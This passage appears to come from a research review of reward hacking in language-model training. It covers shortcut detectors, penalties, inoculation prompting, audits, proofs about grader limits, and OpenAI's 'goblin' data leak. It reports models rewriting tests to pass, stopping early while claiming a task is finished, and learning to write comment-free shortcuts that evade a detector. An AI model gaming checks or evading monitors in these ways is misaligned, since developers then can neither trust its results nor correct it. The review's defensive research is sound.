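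False alarms matter less, because a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the 15,412 honest solutions in that dataset would remove only about 154 of them. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for flagging and discard anything doubtful, as long as the false alarms do not remove most of the honest answers to hard problems.

Jiang and colleagues built a detector that combines a model's internal activations as it writes code with simple features of the finished files. It caught 99% of shortcuts on new problems while wrongly flagging 1% of honest attempts. However, the model had produced those shortcuts under prompts that encouraged them. Several detectors tested on the 37 shortcuts that appeared without encouragement caught only 70% to 87% at the same kind of threshold. At those rates, between 24 and 56 of 187 hacks would be missed. The sample is small, but accidental contamination resembles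 these shortcuts more than the encouraged ones.

Detectors also did worse on kinds of cheating that were missing from their training data. They still detected unfamiliar shortcuts in the solution file, but had much more trouble detecting changes to the tests. A developer should therefore measure a filter on the actual data instead of relying on its score in another setting.

The choice of examples to check can matter as much as the quality of the judge. Jiang and colleagues' first round of labelling mostly skipped attempts that had failed the visible tests and had not changed them, and it missed 8,413 of 34,273 shortcuts. Most of these were in failed attempts, so a filter that keeps only passing answers would remove them. In a transcript with several turns, a model might rewrite a test, undo the change and then pass honestly. The final files would look clean, but a student model that imitates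 the whole transcript would still learn from the attempted shortcut.

### Remedies for the arithmetic puzzles

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, which hacked most heavily after contaminated SFT and RL. One removed the hacks before SFT, while the others kept the contaminated SFT and changed the RL.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacks before SFT | Near zero throughout RL | About 0.78, the highest |
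| Lower the reward for hacks | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps rising |
| Tell the model not to change the test | Below 20% | About 0.40 |
| Use a stricter prohibition | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the prompt is removed | Falls early, then partly recovers |

Removing the hacks worked best and required checking a fixed dataset only once. The check was unusually easy because a program can evaluate the expression and compare it with the target. Most real tasks have no exact check of this kind.

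The prohibitions stopped the hacking faster than the penalties did, but they also damaged honest performance. The stricter one told the model that any trick would invalidate its solution, and the model solved nothing. Khalifa and colleagues do not explain why. In Hu and colleagues' experiments at Meta, by contrast, models kept hacking despite similar prohibitions. Prompts are therefore an unreliable remedy for contaminated data.

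### Why the size of a penalty matters

Khalifa and colleagues' penalty reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and the largest reduction worked best. It also lowered hacking on other tasks, from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

Even after the largest penalty, a hack earns more reward than an honest failure. If one of eight answers is a hack with a reward of 0.25 and the other seven fail, the hack gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as with a reward of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four of the other answers pass honestly, the penalty changes the hack's advantage from +0.77 to −0.59. Such a penalty therefore discourages hacking only on prompts where the model also finds honest solutions. The penalty probably worked for Qwen2.5-7B because the model could learn to solve most of the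 puzzles.

Jiang and colleagues tested larger penalties on prompts that permitted cheating. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times their detector's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A hack with a score of 1 therefore earns 1 − λ, which is more than an honest failure earns unless λ is at least 1.

| Penalty λ | Share of passing solutions that cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 82% to 91% |
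| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2% to 3% |
| 10 | 1% to 5% |

These results are for held-out problems during the first 120 steps of RL. With λ at 2 or 10, honest passes also rose, from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%. The runs with λ at 1 stopped cheating too, but only after further training.

A model trained with a penalty for detected shortcuts can learn to evade the detector. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on word frequencies in the code, the model learned to write shortcuts with hardly any comments. By step 240, the detector gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a low score, and 46% of passing training solutions used shortcuts again. Filtering a fixed dataset avoids this problem because the teacher has already written its answers and isn't rewarded for evading the filter.

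### Inoculation prompting

Wichers et al. and Tan et al. both described inoculation prompting in 2025. In this method, the developer includes an instruction to misbehave in the prompts, but only during training. The instruction gives the model a reason for the behaviour, so the model can learn to misbehave when asked instead of in general.

During RL, Khalifa and colleagues added a note to each puzzle saying that the test had a loophole and that the model could rewrite the test to return "True". Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole almost every time with the note and almost never without it.

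Inoculation prompting has a serious drawback as a way to clean data, because it leaves the behaviour in the model. The inoculation prompt acts as a trigger, and similar prompts might bring the behaviour back. Clarke and colleagues trained models on a combination of hacks, an inoculation prompt and clean data, which made the models more misaligned when the prompt was present. Tests without the prompt would miss this misalignment.

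The developer also has to know what to inoculate against. Khalifa and colleagues described the exact trick in their note, but a developer whose data were contaminated by accident may not know which tricks the data contain. A developer who can describe the hacks can often delete them instead. Inoculation is more useful during RL, where new hacks keep appearing and the developer may be unable to fix the reward.

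Finally, the method can reduce useful learning. In the puzzles, a model that follows the note does not need to solve anything, which may be why true reward fell early in training.

### More varied demonstrations and better tasks

The honest demonstrations in a dataset can also affect reward hacking. Yao and colleagues studied models that work through a command line, and ran the same RL after SFT on either a narrow dataset or a varied one. The narrow dataset had about 13,600 transcripts, mainly from two sources, and the varied one had about 78,000 from a wider range.

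The RL tasks had imperfect checks, and in some runs the model earned partial credit for passing some of them. After narrow SFT, RL with partial credit raised the training reward but lowered scores on outside benchmarks. The model's responses became shorter, and in its transcripts it stopped early and declared the task finished after passing only some checks. After varied SFT, RL improved the benchmark scores with or without partial credit.

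Yao and colleagues conclude that varied demonstrations reduce reward hacking, because a model with more skills has less need for shortcuts. This fits the evidence that hacks grow fastest where honest answers fail. But they inferred the reduction from benchmark scores and transcripts, and did not report a hacking rate. The varied dataset was also almost six times as large as the one it was compared with, so size could explain part of the difference. They built a smaller varied dataset of 13,600 transcripts for another comparison, but did not use it in this one.

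The tasks also need checking. Yao and colleagues had a language model review a public collection of about 15,000 command-line tasks, and it found at least one problem, such as a weak check, in more than 60% of them. They then removed the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed both times it tried, leaving about 3,500. For models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RL on this smaller set produced larger gains than RL on the full collection, on average 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another.

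Removing tasks with weak checks should help with demonstrations as well as RL. A weak check fails to filter hacks out of the teacher's demonstrations, and it rewards the student for the same hacks during RL. Removing tasks that even a strong model fails also helps, since a hack may be the only way to pass them.

### Why the grader's verdicts are not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that analysing the training records is not guaranteed to find the hacks if the grader's verdicts are the only check on the answers. This holds even if the records include every prompt, response and verdict, as well as the model's weights and gradients. The proofs assume that the grader accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

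One HumanEval hack always returns 1 instead of finding the largest divisor. If the task had been to return 1 for every number, the same function would be correct, and the grader would give the same verdicts. Training would also be the same, because it depends only on the verdicts.

Moya and colleagues' first result (Proposition 4.1) applies this argument to detecting whether any hacks exist. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are hacks. The grader's verdicts are the same in both, so the records have the same distribution. An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

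Knowing that hacks exist does not reveal which answers are hacks (Proposition 4.2). For any accepted answer, two possible sets of true labels disagree about it but lead to the same record. If a monitor calls the answer correct, it is right under one set and wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two sets therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

A training method that uses only the record also cannot guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct answers (Proposition 4.3). If the true labels of the hacks and the correct answers were swapped, the record would stay the same, so the method would make the same adjustments. Any adjustment that removed hacks before the swap would now remove correct answers.

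These proofs concern RL, but the same reasoning applies to demonstrations selected by the same grader, so passing it is no reason to trust them more.

The results rule out only guarantees that hold whatever the true labels are. A monitor can still work if it uses information from outside the grader's verdicts, such as knowledge of the task, which can exclude many possibilities. A reader who knows that the function should find divisors can see that always returning 1 is wrong. A program that compares two versions of a test file relies on the knowledge that the model should not have changed it.

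### Checking some of the answers

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. Their method uses the audited hacks to correct each RL update. Let g be the gradient of the average reward, and let p_A be the probability of the hacks that the audits found. The corrected update follows

g − λP∇p_A,

where λ sets the strength of the correction and P removes any part of it that points along g. The correction therefore does not change how fast the pass rate is rising at that moment. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

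On a digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of answers correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2% were.

Auditing a random quarter was probably enough because the hacks all copied the misleading hint in the prompt, so evidence about one helped suppress the others. Suppressing more varied hacks might take many more audits. The audits in this experiment also made no mistakes. In a simulation with a small neural network, auditing a small fixed set of answers left hacking common, and hacking fell close to zero only as the set grew.

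Moya and colleagues show that random audits can give an unbiased estimate of the correction, provided that every accepted answer has a known, nonzero chance of being audited. If a developer audits only suspicious answers, this guarantee doesn't cover the rest.

### A leak in a real training run

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents how an unwanted habit entered the SFT data of a commercial model. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

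The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality's playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. Although the reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, mentions of these words without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's RL outputs then became SFT data, which could reinforce the habit in later training.

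A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing the two words. It also showed that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. It still had the habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

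The goblin case shows that a quirk of the proxy reward can pass from RL into later SFT data without anyone intending it. OpenAI does not say how many examples the SFT data contained or how much they contributed, and a fondness for goblins is much less serious than cheating on tests. The quirk was also easy to trace because a word search could find the examples, whereas rewritten tests and special-cased outputs have no single word in common to search for.

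### What to do with a new dataset

The best-supported step is to check demonstrations against the real goal before SFT. Khalifa and colleagues' clean run is strong evidence for this, but only for one model on one task. Moya and colleagues explain with proofs why the original grader is not enough. For code, a developer can make the test files read-only, run hidden tests the teacher never saw, and have people or another model read a random sample of the answers. Hidden tests can have gaps too, so passing them does not prove an answer is honest.

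A developer should also record which model wrote each example, under what prompt, and how many attempts it took. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing outputs from different settings, which requires a record of the settings. The number of attempts shows where filtering is likely to have concentrated hacks. The evidence that such records prevent contamination is indirect, but they take little effort to keep, and they let the developer remove every example from a teacher model that later turns out to cheat.

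These records should stay out of the student's training text, because a teacher's name or a distinctive system prompt could become a trigger. Removing the users' names eliminated the effect in Clarke and colleagues' German experiments. The support for this step is moderate, because no experiment has tested it on accidental reward hacks. Some identifying marks can't be removed, such as a subject that only one teacher covered. Having several teachers write examples for each subject might help.

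Testing each part of a dataset separately can miss a problem. Clarke and colleagues found that bad examples had an effect only after they added clean ones. A better test is to train one small model on the full mixture and another on the mixture without the suspect source. If the two behave differently, the source is probably responsible, though each needs several runs to check that the difference isn't due to chance. Filtering out visible hacks does not rule out subliminal transfer, so this comparison is most useful when the student and the teacher share a base model.

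The final step is to repeat the hacking tests during and after RL, with and without likely triggers. There is strong evidence for doing this, since models that almost never hacked after SFT went on to hack almost every puzzle. A developer can also run a short round of RL on problems with a known loophole before the full run. If the model starts to exploit the loophole much sooner than one trained on data from another source, the SFT data are worth rechecking.
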